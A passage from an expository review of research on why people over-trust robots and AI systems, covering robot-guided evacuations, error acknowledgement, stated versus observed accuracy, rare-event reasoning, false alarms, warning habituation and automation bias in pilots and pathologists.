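The simulations also prompted people to think about the robot's record in ways the real building did not. In the mazes, people had to decide explicitly whether they wanted the robot's help. In Nayyar and Wagner's simulation, they answered a question about its performance just before the emergency.

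*The Development of Overtrust*, an analysis by outside researchers, suggests that real danger may increase over-trust because frightened people hand responsibility to the robot. But many of the evacuees said they did not feel endangered, which counts against this explanation. The robot's physical presence may matter more. Wagner and colleagues cite an experiment by Bainbridge and colleagues in which people threw books in the trash when a robot in the room told them to, but not when the robot gave the instruction over a video link.

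*Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015) also used a physically present robot, which played a home companion. It asked visitors to do odd things, such as throw away private letters or pour orange juice into a flower pot. According to Wagner and colleagues, people carried out an odd request despite the robot's earlier errors. Booth and colleagues add that people were less willing to do things that could not be undone. So the participants were still judging the requests, though they seem to have paid more attention to the possible harm than to the robot's record. There was no emergency or time pressure, which suggests that people can comply with a faulty robot without either.

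Wagner's group later staged another surprise evacuation, reported in *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023). A smoke alarm went off during what 112 people thought was a different experiment, and a robot offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit. About 95% followed it. This confirms on a larger scale that people will follow a robot in a real building, but the figure combines all the study's conditions, so it does not isolate the effect of an earlier failure.

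### When the robot acknowledges its own mistake

Robinette and his co-authors concluded that robots in dangerous situations must either work perfectly or "clearly indicate when they are malfunctioning". In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) tested how people react when a robot gives this kind of indication after an error. Each of 54 people solved six tangram puzzles with a one-armed robot, taking turns to place the pieces. The researchers programmed the robot to fail in the second, fourth and sixth puzzles. It froze for 15 seconds, put a triangle where a parallelogram belonged, or failed to close its gripper and carried on as if it were holding a piece.

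Each participant saw three of these failures, and the robot reacted differently to each. After one, it carried on without comment. After another, it said that something might have gone wrong, apologised and asked the person to make any repairs. After the remaining one, it named the error, apologised and, if it had misplaced or failed to grip a piece, corrected the mistake. Eighteen participants saw the same type of failure three times, and 36 saw one of each type.

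The experimenters had told everyone beforehand that the robot might occasionally make minor errors. Participants still rated their trust at 6.66 out of 7 after the first puzzle, which went perfectly. Trust fell to 5.69 after the first failure, and their rating of the robot's intelligence fell from 4.67 to 4.19 out of 5. The study had no unwarned group, so we can't tell whether the warning lowered the initial trust rating, but that rating could not have been much higher.

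Acknowledging the failure raised people's trust in the robot after it had misplaced a piece or failed to grip one. The vague admission raised trust about as much as the full explanation with a repair, with no significant differences between them. Ratings of the robot's intelligence followed much the same pattern, except that after a misplaced piece only the full explanation clearly raised them. After a freeze, acknowledgement had no significant effect on either rating, perhaps because the robot had resumed by itself and there was nothing to repair. Whether the robot repeated one type of failure or made different ones had no significant effect on trust. It affected intelligence ratings only after the second failure, when people who had seen two different errors rated the robot lower than those who had seen the same error twice.

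Higher trust would be reasonable if an admission showed that the robot reliably reported its errors, but in this experiment the same robot said nothing about another of its three failures. However, Tabatabaei and colleagues measured only ratings, participants did not have to decide whether to rely on the robot, and the failures were harmless.

In the Georgia Tech group's simulations, which measured whether people followed the robot, an apology could win followers back. Wagner reports that apologies and promises to do better worked mainly when the robot made them during the emergency, as it asked people to follow it again. They had much less effect immediately after the mistake. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) found that explanations made people more likely to follow a robot against the movement of a crowd, even when the explanations contained no useful information. An admission of error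 can therefore reassure people. To warn them, the robot would have to say that its current directions may be wrong, not just apologise for its earlier ones.

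## Why does a run of successes outweigh a stated warning?

The Volvo drivers heard a warning and then watched the car drive well for half an hour, so their crashes cannot show how much each affected them. To separate the two effects, researchers have to vary what they tell people about a system independently of how well it performs. Several teams have done this with AI models that make predictions, using a low stated accuracy as a general warning and a good score on the task as the run of successes.

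### Stated accuracy against observed accuracy

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,994 people to predict the outcomes of forty real speed dates. For each date, participants read a profile, guessed whether one person would want to see the other again, saw a model's prediction and could then change their guess. Four groups each read a different figure for the model's accuracy on a large data set (60%, 70%, 90% or 95%), and a fifth read no figure. All five groups saw the same predictions. After twenty dates, participants saw their own score and were told that the model had got 80% right.

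The model's stated accuracy affected how often people adopted its predictions and how much they said they trusted it, but the effect shrank after they saw the model be right 80% of the time. Paying some participants ten cents for each correct answer made no significant difference. In a second experiment, the stated accuracy still mattered after people saw a screen reporting 100% accuracy, but it had at most a very small effect after a screen reporting 55%. A third experiment found that observed accuracy changed people's trust regardless of the stated accuracy.

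In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) found that low stated accuracy had the least effect on how much people relied on a model. People who had read nothing about its accuracy agreed with it in about 75% of their final answers, and switched to its answer in 30% of the cases where they had first disagreed. Reading that it was right only 60% or 70% of the time did not change either rate. Reading that it was right 90% or 95% of the time raised agreement only to about 80%.

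Following a model that was right 60% of the time may have been reasonable, despite the warning. In a later experiment with the same kind of task, people's own first guesses were right 53.6% of the time in the first twenty dates and 62.8% in the next twenty. Someone who guesses little better than a coin toss loses nothing by following such a model.

In that later experiment, reported in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022), 1,224 people also saw a confidence score with each prediction. The stated accuracy was 60% or 90%, and the model got either 55% or 95% of the first twenty dates right. Before people knew the model's score, reading 90% instead of 60% had small effects. Among those whose model would score 55%, it raised agreement by 2.9 percentage points and switching by 5.5 points (both 0.17 standard deviations). Self-reported trust rose by 0.37 standard deviations.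 High confidence scores increased people's belief that individual predictions were correct, by 0.72 standard deviations, but did not reliably make them follow the model more. Once people had seen the model's score, its accuracy, especially its observed accuracy, had a larger effect than the confidence scores on every measure except that belief.

Twenty predictions can be strong evidence when they clash this sharply with the stated figure, although Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that it may be irrational to put so much weight on so few. A model that is right 60% of the time would get 19 or more out of 20 right only about once in 1,900 attempts, so people who had read 60% and then saw 95% had good reason to doubt the stated figure. By contrast, a user should expect a hundred successes in a row from a machine that fails once in a thousand uses, so such a run gives no reason to doubt a warning that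 it fails that often.

Participants in both experiments also learned the model's record from a summary screen, without finding out which predictions had been right. They were comparing two statistics, one from an unfamiliar data set and one from the task they were doing. The results show that people prefer the figure from their own task, but don't quite show that experience outweighs words.

People may make little use of a system's stated accuracy even when it is explained to them. In a study by He and colleagues, 281 people predicted loan outcomes with help from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Explaining the figure with analogies did not help them follow the system when it was right and reject it when it was wrong. A second study, in which 248 people each saw analogies from several domains, found the same. Participants relied on the system too little, and He and colleagues suspect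 that participants overestimated their own skill. So people can also neglect a stated accuracy when it should encourage them to trust a system.

The skin-lesion study by Ventura and colleagues seems to show a much larger advantage for experience. Participants received one of five briefings, which ranged from one without examples to one with the warning about rotation and blur. Each participant then judged one of five sets of 15 photographs. The researchers measured calibration as the distance between people's trust in the predictions and the AI's actual performance, using six benchmarks. On average, the set of photographs explained 30.6% of the variation in that distance, and the briefing explained another 3.2%.

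Much of this tenfold gap may come from the arithmetic. Most of the benchmarks differed between sets because the AI did better on some photographs than on others. Suppose everyone rated their trust at 70 out of 100, and the AI was right on 70% of one set and 90% of another. The distance between trust and accuracy would be zero for one set and 20 for the other, even though the photographs had not affected anyone's trust. In the trust ratings, the photographs explained only slightly more of the variation (6.4%) than the briefing did (5.4%). Participants never learned the true diagnoses, so they could judge the AI's performance only from the scores and images on the screen. Ventura and colleagues found no evidence that calibration improved over the 15 cases. The warning was the only part of the briefing that reliably affected calibration, and it did so only in people's ratings of individual cases.

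In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams from written prompts. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, and the failures were either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents each time it produced the right diagram. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five.

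So failures reduced reliance, but not by much. A person who expected the same error rate to continue, and cared only about average winnings, would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. Participants may have bid low overall because they had to write their own prompts and doubted that they could, but this doubt would not explain why bids fell by only 22% when the tool's success rate fell by 44%.

Average bids did not differ significantly between participants who saw the tool fail on simple diagrams (23 cents) and those who saw it fail on complex ones (25 cents). Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more, because those failures are more surprising. Participants may have just counted the failures, though we can't tell from the average bids whether they also noticed which diagrams caused them.

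### Reading the odds and living with them

A warning describes a rare failure, but a user's own record usually contains no failures. Psychologists call choices based on stated odds "decisions from description" and choices based on a person's own encounters "decisions from experience". In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) compared the two kinds of decision in a study of 100 students. In one problem, the students chose between losing 3 points for certain and taking a 10% chance of losing 32. Some read these odds. Others saw two unmarked buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see what it produced before making one choice that counted. Of the students who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who sampled the buttons.

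Part of the reason is that people sampled so little. The median was 15 presses in total per problem, and small samples usually contain fewer rare events than the true odds suggest. Twelve of the 25 students who sampled this gamble saw the large loss less often than expected, and all twelve chose to gamble. Of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected, six gambled. Recent outcomes also seemed to count for more. Across all six problems, the later half of a student's samples correctly predicted 75% of choices, compared with 59% for the earlier half.

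Researchers disagree about whether people neglect rare events or have just seldom encountered them. In *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, Barron and Ursino (2013) report that Fox and Hadar attributed the apparent neglect to sampling error, meaning that people had seldom encountered the rare event. Barron and Ursino argue that people give rare events too little weight even after accounting for sampling error. The dispute matters for warnings because stating the true odds should correct people's judgment if they only lack information.

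Barron, Leider and Stack (2008), in *The effect of safe experience on a warning's impact*, told people the odds of a loss and also let them experience the results of their choices. Participants chose between two buttons a hundred times. One always paid 10 cents, and the other paid 13 cents but had a 1-in-1,000 chance on each press of costing them $15. Half the participants learned of this risk before they started. The other half learned of it after fifty rounds and were told it had been there from the beginning.

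By the second half of the game, everyone had received the same warning. In the version that also showed what the unchosen button would have paid, everyone had seen the same outcomes too, so an ideal reasoner would choose the same way regardless of when the warning came. But people warned at the start pressed the risky button in 53% of the remaining rounds, while people warned halfway through pressed it in 80%. This comparison left out the few who had seen the $15 loss. Another version postponed any loss until the end so that it could include everyone, and the figures were 46% and 71%. Barron and colleagues attribute most of the difference to people giving an early warning more weight, and the rest to a habit of repeating recent choices.

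The late warning did not necessarily hurt the people who received it. The risky button paid about 11.5 cents a press on average, including the loss, so continuing to press it was the better bet for anyone who cared only about average winnings. But when Barron and colleagues fully described both buttons to 50 other people and asked them to commit to a hundred rounds, only about a quarter of the choices were for the risky one. The early warning therefore brought people closer to what they would have chosen if they had known all the facts.

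In a further version of the experiment, 60 participants watched fifty pairs of outcomes without choosing, then played fifty rounds for money. The timing of the warning no longer made a significant difference, and even those warned at the start chose the risky button 77% of the time. This suggests that someone who reads a warning, watches a flawless demonstration and only then starts using a product may give the warning little weight. By this account, the Volvo drivers should have been more likely to heed their warning, because they received it early and were responsible for the car throughout, but more than a quarter still hit the object.

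Barron and colleagues also describe how use of cisapride, a stomach drug, changed after the US Food and Drug Administration ordered its strongest form of warning for it in 1995. Use by new patients fell by 17%, while use by existing patients rose by 2%. Existing patients may have differed in other ways, such as already knowing that the drug helped them. Similarly, research on product labels shows that people who feel familiar with a product are less likely to comply with its warnings. Conzola, in *Effects of Advertising on Product Risk Perception and Warning Effectiveness*, calls this one of the most consistent findings in the field. How familiar people feel with a product does not closely match how much they have used it.

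### How far should a hundred clean runs change a belief?

Becoming more confident after a run of successes can be reasonable. Suppose a user reads that a system fails 1 time in 20 and treats this as equivalent to having seen one failure in 20 uses. Statisticians write that belief as Beta(1, 19), a distribution over possible failure rates with an average of 1/20, or 5%. Each success adds one to the second number, and each failure adds one to the first. After 100 uses without a failure, the belief is Beta(1, 119) and the estimated failure rate is 1/120, or about 0.83%. That is just below the 0.85% at which checking stopped being worthwhile in Lijo's example of reviewing drafts, so this user could reasonably stop checking.

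Guo and Yang (2021) built a model of trust on this principle in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human–Robot Teaming*. They represent a person's trust in a robot as a Beta distribution that changes with each success and failure, and they let successes and failures carry different weights. Yin and colleagues cite evidence for such a difference from factory simulations by Yu and colleagues, in which a system's failures affected trust more than its successes did.

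How quickly the warning fades depends on how much evidence the user thinks lies behind it. The table starts each user at 5% and changes only that:

| The user treats the warning as equal to | Estimate at the start | After 100 clean runs | After 300 clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 uses with 1 failure | 5% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 200 uses with 10 failures | 5% | 3.3% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 uses with 50 failures | 5% | 4.5% | 3.8% |

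A notice that a system "can make mistakes" gives no figures and mentions no tests, so users have little reason to give it more weight than a few dozen uses of their own. If a manufacturer has tested the system a thousand times, saying so in the warning could keep users heeding it for longer, provided they believe the claim and the tests resemble how they use the system.

Rare failures make the problem worse because most people never see one. If a system fails once in 1,000 uses, the chance of 300 uses without a failure is 0.999^300, or about 74%. About three in four users would therefore have only successes to weigh against the warning. The rest would have seen at least one failure, which could affect them strongly. For the user who began with Beta(1, 19), a single failure in 300 uses would double the final estimate from 0.3% to 0.6%.

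The calculation so far assumes that users notice every failure. A bookkeeper who pays a total without opening the invoice counts it as a success even if it is wrong. Suppose the assistant fails 1 time in 20, but the bookkeeper notices only a fifth of its errors. The chance of seeing no errors in 100 runs is then about 37%, compared with 0.6% for someone who notices them all. As people check less, the assistant's record looks better to them, which gives them a reason to check even less.

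The calculation has a more serious flaw when a warning concerns a particular situation, because it treats every use as a fair test of the same failure rate. For example, a car's manual may warn about objects in the lane. A driver who has made 100 trips without meeting such an object has not tested that warning.

A careful driver would keep separate estimates of how often the car fails in ordinary driving and how often it fails when there is an object in the lane. The first might start as Beta(1, 19), an expected failure rate of 5%, and the second as Beta(9, 1), a rate of 90%. After 100 ordinary trips without a failure, the estimate for ordinary driving falls to 0.8%, while the estimate for objects stays at 90%. A driver who keeps only one estimate, that the car fails less than 1% of the time, will apply it to a bag in the road too and underestimate the chance of failure by a factor of more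 than 100.

Forming one overall impression of a system's ability is an understandable mistake. We can usually expect a human driver who handles curves and traffic smoothly to steer round a bag in the road, because both tasks use the same eyesight and judgement. A machine may keep to its lane very well but be unable to detect a stationary object. Success in one situation is evidence about another only if both depend on the same abilities, and users seldom know whether they do. The bids in the diagram experiment are consistent with people forming one overall impression, but do not prove it.

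### Confidence that comes before any experience

Some users start out with more confidence in AI than the warning justifies. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do the same*, gave people a warning about an AI system that did not exist. Participants saw a letter for a twentieth of a second and picked which of two letters it was. They believed that in half the trials an AI was adjusting the pace of the task to their stress, which it measured through electrodes on their fingers. The pace actually varied at random throughout.

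Before starting, 31 of the 64 participants read that the system had improved earlier users' performance and reduced their stress. The other 33 read that it was unreliable and risky, and that it had worsened performance and increased stress. This warning was blunter than those on most products because it predicted harm in normal use. Yet participants estimated their score at about 142 out of 200 with the AI and 130 without it, averaging their answers from before and after the task. The description they read made no clear difference to these estimates.

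The experiment had so few participants that it could have missed a modest effect. Participants who had read the negative description were somewhat less optimistic when asked a more general question about how well they would perform with the AI, but the difference did not reach the researchers' threshold. Only 27 participants fully believed that an AI was adjusting the task, and 10 did not believe it at all. The experiment also had no group that read a neutral description.

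A follow-up with 90 people suggests that some had not taken in the warning. Everyone read the negative description and answered questions about it, but only 46 had to answer correctly before continuing. The other 44 expected about 20 more correct responses out of 200 with the AI than without it. The 46 who had to answer correctly expected only about three more, which was not distinguishable from zero. They were still mildly optimistic, rating their expected performance with the AI at 4.6 on a seven-point scale where 4 was neutral, compared with 5.1 in the other group. They also expected to be faster with it.

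Making people read the warning properly removed one form of optimism and weakened the others, but the group as a whole still did not expect the AI to make them worse. In terms of the earlier calculation, these people already had a belief about failure rates before they read the warning. If someone's past use of other software gives them a belief of Beta(1, 199), they expect a failure rate of 0.5%. If they then treat a warning of 1 failure in 20 as equal to 20 more uses, their belief becomes Beta(2, 218), and their estimate rises to only 0.9% before they have used the new system.

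### False alarms and reliable silence

A case-specific warning avoids some of these problems because it identifies the situation that differs from the user's record. But people also learn from experience how far to trust an alarm, and when failures are rare, even a good alarm is usually wrong. Suppose a system fails in 1 of every 1,000 periods, and its alarm detects 95% of failures but also sounds in 1% of normal periods. In 100,000 periods, the alarm will catch 95 of the 100 failures and sound in 999 of the 99,900 normal periods. Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, or about 9%, will be real.

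Users therefore see mostly false alarms, and about 40% of them will get at least ten before a real one. Someone who then stops responding is right that most alarms are false, but may still be acting unwisely. A one-minute check after each alarm is worthwhile if it catches the failure and an undetected failure would waste more than about 12 minutes, even though the user will find nothing wrong 10 times out of 11. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would make about half of all alarms real.

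Silence from the same system is far more informative. In the 98,906 periods without an alarm, there are only five failures, or one in nearly 20,000. This is why Meyer's distinction between complying with an alarm and relying on its silence matters. People have reason to stop complying after false alarms and to stop relying on silence after missed failures. An operator of this system could sensibly doubt its alarms but trust its silence, a difference that a single rating of trust would hide.

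People seem to learn separately how far to trust a system's alarms and how far to trust its silence. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) combined results from earlier experiments on alarms. People acted on alarms without checking more often when a larger share of them were real, and they accepted silence without checking more often when it was more dependable. Schuler also ran an experiment in which 125 people did a tracking task while an automated aid looked for threats in images. They adjusted their responses to alarms and to silence independently as they saw how each turned out. They also gave up some accuracy in finding threats so they could focus more on tracking.

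Schuler then tested whether it helped to tell people beforehand how likely the aid was to be right. Those who were told adapted slightly faster than those who were not. This comparison is closer to real use than the speed-dating experiments, because people saw the result of each decision as they went along. They would have learned the odds even without being told, because the aid made enough errors during the session for them to see. A very reliable machine would make too few errors for people to learn this way.

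Trusting the alarm's silence has the same weakness as trusting a run of successes. The figure of one failure in nearly 20,000 silent periods holds only for the mix of failures on which the alarm's 95% detection rate is based, so it does not cover hazards the system cannot detect, such as the bag in the lane.

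## Why do people overlook or discount signs that a machine is wrong?

When a machine fails without sounding an alarm, signs of the failure are often still in view, on another gauge or on the invoice itself. People can miss or override those signs, and a warning from the machine can fail to help them for the same reasons. Suppose the bookkeeper's assistant puts an amber mark beside any total it may have misread. The mark can fail at four stages:

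| Stage | What the bookkeeper does |
|---|---|
| Not noticed | Copies the total without looking at the mark |
| Noticed but not understood | Sees the mark and takes it for a comment on the quality of the scan |
| Understood but outweighed | Knows the total may be wrong, but goes by the assistant's good record |
| Accepted but not acted on | Thinks the total is wrong, but pays it because the payment run closes in five minutes |

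A bookkeeper may make the same wrong payment after missing the warning mark or after seeing and discounting it, so a study that only counts wrong payments cannot show which happened. A brighter mark would help only a bookkeeper who had missed it. Most of the Volvo drivers who crashed had noticed the object, since they were looking at it and expected the car to deal with it.

### Did the pilots look at the other gauges?

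In *Electronic Checklists* (1992), Mosier, Palmer and Degani tested how pilots in a simulator responded to an engine fire. An automated checklist advised some of them to shut down the engine that was not burning, although other cockpit indicators contradicted this advice. According to *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026), 75% of these pilots followed the advice, while 25% of those using a traditional checklist made the same mistake.

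We can't tell from those percentages whether the pilots had looked at the other indicators. Jovchevski and colleagues call it weak automation bias when people follow a machine without checking contrary evidence that is easy to reach, and strong automation bias when they know of the evidence and follow the machine anyway. In the strong form, people notice the evidence but give it less weight than the machine's output.

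Skitka's report for NASA covers five studies. The first was the flight simulation in which students often followed wrong instructions despite a warning, and the last three tried to separate these explanations. In the third study, seventy students read a written version of the engine fire, in which the computer reported a fire in engine 1 but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. The researchers checked that the students had understood both messages, then asked which engine they would shut down if, for example, the computer was right 50% of the time and the gauges 80%.

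The students mostly chose the more reliable source. With each choice scored as +1 for the computer and −1 for the gauges, the average was 0.01. The averages for the other two scenarios, an overheating car engine and a nuclear reactor, were −0.01 and 0.04. Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had probably followed wrong instructions because they did not check the instruments, not because they checked and then discounted the readings.

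The inference is indirect because a written scenario presents both messages together, states how reliable each is and involves no steering. It shows that people can weigh a computer fairly against a gauge when they have read both, but it doesn't show where the students in the simulator were looking. The averages also hide a split in the answers to the engine scenario, which fell into two clusters, one leaning towards the computer and the other towards the gauges.

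In the car and reactor scenarios, students also tended to follow whichever source indicated that they should act. In the reactor scenario, the average was 0.36 when the computer indicated a shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges did. The wrong instructions in the simulator were usually to act when the instruments indicated no action or a different one, so some of the apparent deference to the aid may have been a preference for action. That preference can't explain the engine fire, where both sources indicated shutting down an engine.

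Some students in the first study seem to have left responsibility for the task to the aid. On a questionnaire, those who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more commission errors (a correlation of 0.66) and more omission errors (0.44). But they answered after the flights, so they may have been describing behavior they had just noticed in themselves.

### Attention goes to the task that seems to need it

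Researchers had mostly studied complacency in people who monitor machines and automation bias in people who take advice from machines. In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey argued that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. A person who trusts a machine looks less often at the raw information behind its output and uses the time for other work. Usually nothing goes wrong, which seems to confirm that they didn't need to look. When the machine does fail, they miss a problem it did not flag or follow wrong advice without checking it. Even someone looking at the right gauge may not take in the reading.

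Jovchevski and colleagues note that Parasuraman and Manzey trace both phenomena to over-trust, which people may not be aware of. The attention part of this account fits Skitka's students better than the trust part. The students underrated the aid, but they had to track a moving target constantly and check the gauges only intermittently.

A review by Lyell and Coiera (2017), cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, found automation bias even in people with only one task, such as reading heart traces or looking for cancer on scans. Competing tasks therefore don't fully explain the bias. In such work, the difficulty of checking the machine may matter more than the number of tasks.

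*Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996) reports a test of how well people notice a rare failure. Participants monitored an automated system that failed only once in half an hour. When they had other tasks at the same time, they were more likely to notice a failure in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. A late failure followed a longer run of good performance, but participants were also more tired by then, so the result does not isolate the effect of trust.

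Controlling a system seems to help people notice its failures. *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (Strauch, 2017) describes an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which people controlling a system by hand detected its failures better than people monitoring an automatic controller. Someone at the controls can feel a change in how the system responds, whereas someone monitoring it has to see the change.

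In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote about chemical plants and other process industries, where operators oversee automatic controls. Citing Mackworth's 1950 research on vigilance, she argued that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. Operators therefore need an automatic alarm, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators write down readings does not solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

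### Why a familiar warning fades

Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to something they meet repeatedly. Someone who has learned that an alarm is usually false may still read each one and decide not to believe it, but someone who has habituated to the alarm hardly processes it. Habituation can therefore weaken the response even to a warning that is always right.

For *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues scanned people's brains and tracked their eyes while showing them computer security warnings over a five-day working week. Attention to the warnings declined with repetition and recovered only partly between days. It declined much less when the researchers kept changing a warning's appearance.

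The team then ran a three-week field experiment with people who saw warnings about the permissions requested by apps they were installing on their phones. People heeded the warnings less over time, but those whose warnings kept changing in appearance heeded them more than those who saw the standard design. This comparison is the most useful part of the study, because a new look holds attention without making the warning more accurate. If people had simply decided that the warnings were not worth heeding, a change of colour or layout should have made little difference.

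People are especially likely to habituate to a notice that looks the same beside every answer, like the one under the bookkeeper's answer box. In Skitka's second study, half the participants saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid, and it had no effect on their errors. The experiment did not track responses to the word over time, so they may have ignored it from the start.

### Telling people to check, and giving them a partner

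In the second study, 144 students did the same flight simulation, 48 alone and the rest in pairs. The researchers told one group that they could check the aid's instructions against the instruments, and two other groups that they must. The researchers also told one of those two groups that people over-rely on such aids, described omission and commission errors, and explained how to avoid both.

On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce (omission errors) and followed 3.25 of its six wrong instructions (commission errors). None of the measures significantly changed the number of omission errors. Only explaining the two kinds of error reduced commission errors, to 2.59, compared with 3.31 among participants told only that they must check and 3.84 among those told that they could.

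Ordering participants to check had little effect, but also explaining how people go wrong cut commission errors by about a fifth compared with the order alone. Participants who heard the explanation still followed more than two in five wrong instructions. The explanation had no effect on omission errors, perhaps because nothing reminded people of the advice when the aid missed an event, as an instruction from the aid would.

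The second crew member did not help, but the co-pilots had to solve 75 multiplication problems while they watched the instruments, and only the pilots could press the buttons. The result shows only that adding a second busy person is not enough. A partner with nothing to do except check might have caught more.

Evidence on accountability is mixed. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of aircraft with computerized cockpits fly simulated flights, and varied how accountable the pilots were for their performance. This made no significant difference. However, pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. Conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more, so this does not show that making pilots feel accountable would improve their checking.

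Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) that students made fewer errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Accountability may have helped the pilots less because their profession already held them responsible for a safe flight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites the student experiment and Parasuraman and Manzey's review alongside newer studies of AI advice.

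### Seeing a sign without grasping it

Some signs help only people who know what they mean. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse-gas emissions that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had written the figures and planted errors in them. Each figure appeared on the same screen as its source table and the rules for a correct answer.

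People caught 82% of errors involving wrong digits and about 77% of those involving figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that took an understanding of the rules to spot. The evidence was equally available for all of these errors, so much of the gap probably arose because some people didn't understand the rules. Asking those people to pay closer attention might not help them much.

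Bainbridge argued that automation makes this kind of understanding harder to keep. Operators learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the results, and they forget what they do not use. They also need to know the current state of the plant, which takes time to learn. Operators of manually controlled plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system lacks this knowledge, and so may notice an odd reading without knowing what it means.

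People also have difficulty checking a machine that is better at the task than they are. Bainbridge asked how a person can decide which of a computer's decisions to accept if designers use the computer because human judgement is not good enough. The operator can judge only whether a result looks acceptable. By this argument, better automation makes human checking more difficult as well as less frequent. This applies less to the bookkeeper, who can read an invoice total as well as any machine, than to someone reviewing a prediction they could not have made.

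False memories can also hide signs that a machine is wrong. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots were likely to falsely remember seeing the signs they would have expected in the situation. A pilot who expects a fire to trigger several indicators may later recall them all, even if only the automated message appeared. People's own accounts are therefore poor evidence of what they checked.

### When the machine's word outweighs the evidence

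The clearest way to study whether people trust a machine over their own judgement is to record their judgement first. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with an AI's estimate on the screen. The estimates came from a real AI, whose cell detections were highly accurate for about half of the images and contained many errors for the rest.

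The AI improved the experts' estimates overall. Without time pressure, their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. The researchers also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the threshold for one kind of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 aided judgements, or about 7%, an expert moved from the correct side to the wrong side, in agreement with the AI. In 29 others, the AI's correct advice moved an expert from the wrong side to the correct one.

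The 7% is a share of all judgements, including those where the AI was right, so it understates how often experts gave in when the advice was wrong. But no group repeated the task without the AI, so some of the 38 reversals may be chance variation. An expert who estimated 27% the first time might have said 23% the second time anyway.

In a statistical model of the final estimates, the expert's original estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had a weight of 0.44. Rosbach and colleagues call this pull towards the AI anchoring, which means that people's estimates shift towards a number they have seen. They acknowledge that giving roughly equal weight to two independent estimates can be sensible. More worryingly, the experts still moved towards the AI's estimate when it was poor, though by less, so they appear to have discounted bad advice only in part.

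People's existing attitudes to AI are also linked to how well they check its work. A week before the emissions experiment, Beck and colleagues surveyed 1,230 of the participants about AI and automation. Those with more favourable views later missed more of the planted errors and were less accurate overall, while sceptics wrongly rejected more correct figures. The task could not have shaped these earlier answers, but people who like AI may differ from sceptics in other ways that affect their checking.

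The AI's early performance, by contrast, had no clear effect. The first three figures were all correct for half the participants and all wrong for the others, and both groups did about equally well on the remaining seven. Three examples may be too few to form an impression, and participants who missed the early errors would have had no reason to lower their opinion of the AI.

Jovchevski and colleagues give a military example of people following a system they had reason to doubt. During the 2003 Iraq War, the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three aircrew. Investigators found that the operators had accepted its automated classification of threats even though they had seen that some of its displays were wrong. Whether this was strong automation bias depends on how much time the operators had, because Jovchevski and colleagues exclude cases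 in which people could not reasonably have checked the system or acted on what they found.

### Knowing that something is wrong and leaving it

People may let a suspected error stand because correcting it takes work. Beck and colleagues tested this by requiring half their participants to enter the right figure whenever they marked the AI's figure as wrong. The others only had to mark it. Those who had to supply a figure let more wrong figures through.

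Beck and colleagues interpret this as people avoiding effort, but people who had to supply a figure also rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and there was no difference in an analysis that adjusted for participants' characteristics. So the requirement seems to have made people more reluctant to call a figure wrong, whether or not it was. That would be a problem where a missed error does far more harm than a needless correction. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants did not clearly help, though it was worth only £0.75.

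In a control room or a car, a lack of skill may keep people from acting on signs of a fault. Bainbridge pointed out that even experienced operators may lose their skill after years of monitoring a system rather than controlling it. When they take over, they may overcorrect and then be unable to tell whether strange readings come from the original fault or from their own clumsy control. They also tend to have to take over when something is already wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. Because very reliable systems give operators the least practice, Bainbridge concluded that such systems may need the greatest investment in training. Operators who know they are out of practice may hesitate to step in even after recognizing a fault.

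### Where the findings conflict

The evidence is divided on whether people rely more on a machine when they are in a hurry. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which time pressure increased dependence on automation (Rice and colleagues, 2008) and another in which it reduced dependence (Rieger and Manzey, 2022). Consulting a machine takes time, which may partly explain the disagreement. Bainbridge describes an experiment by Ephrath in which a computer aid made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the aid added to their work.

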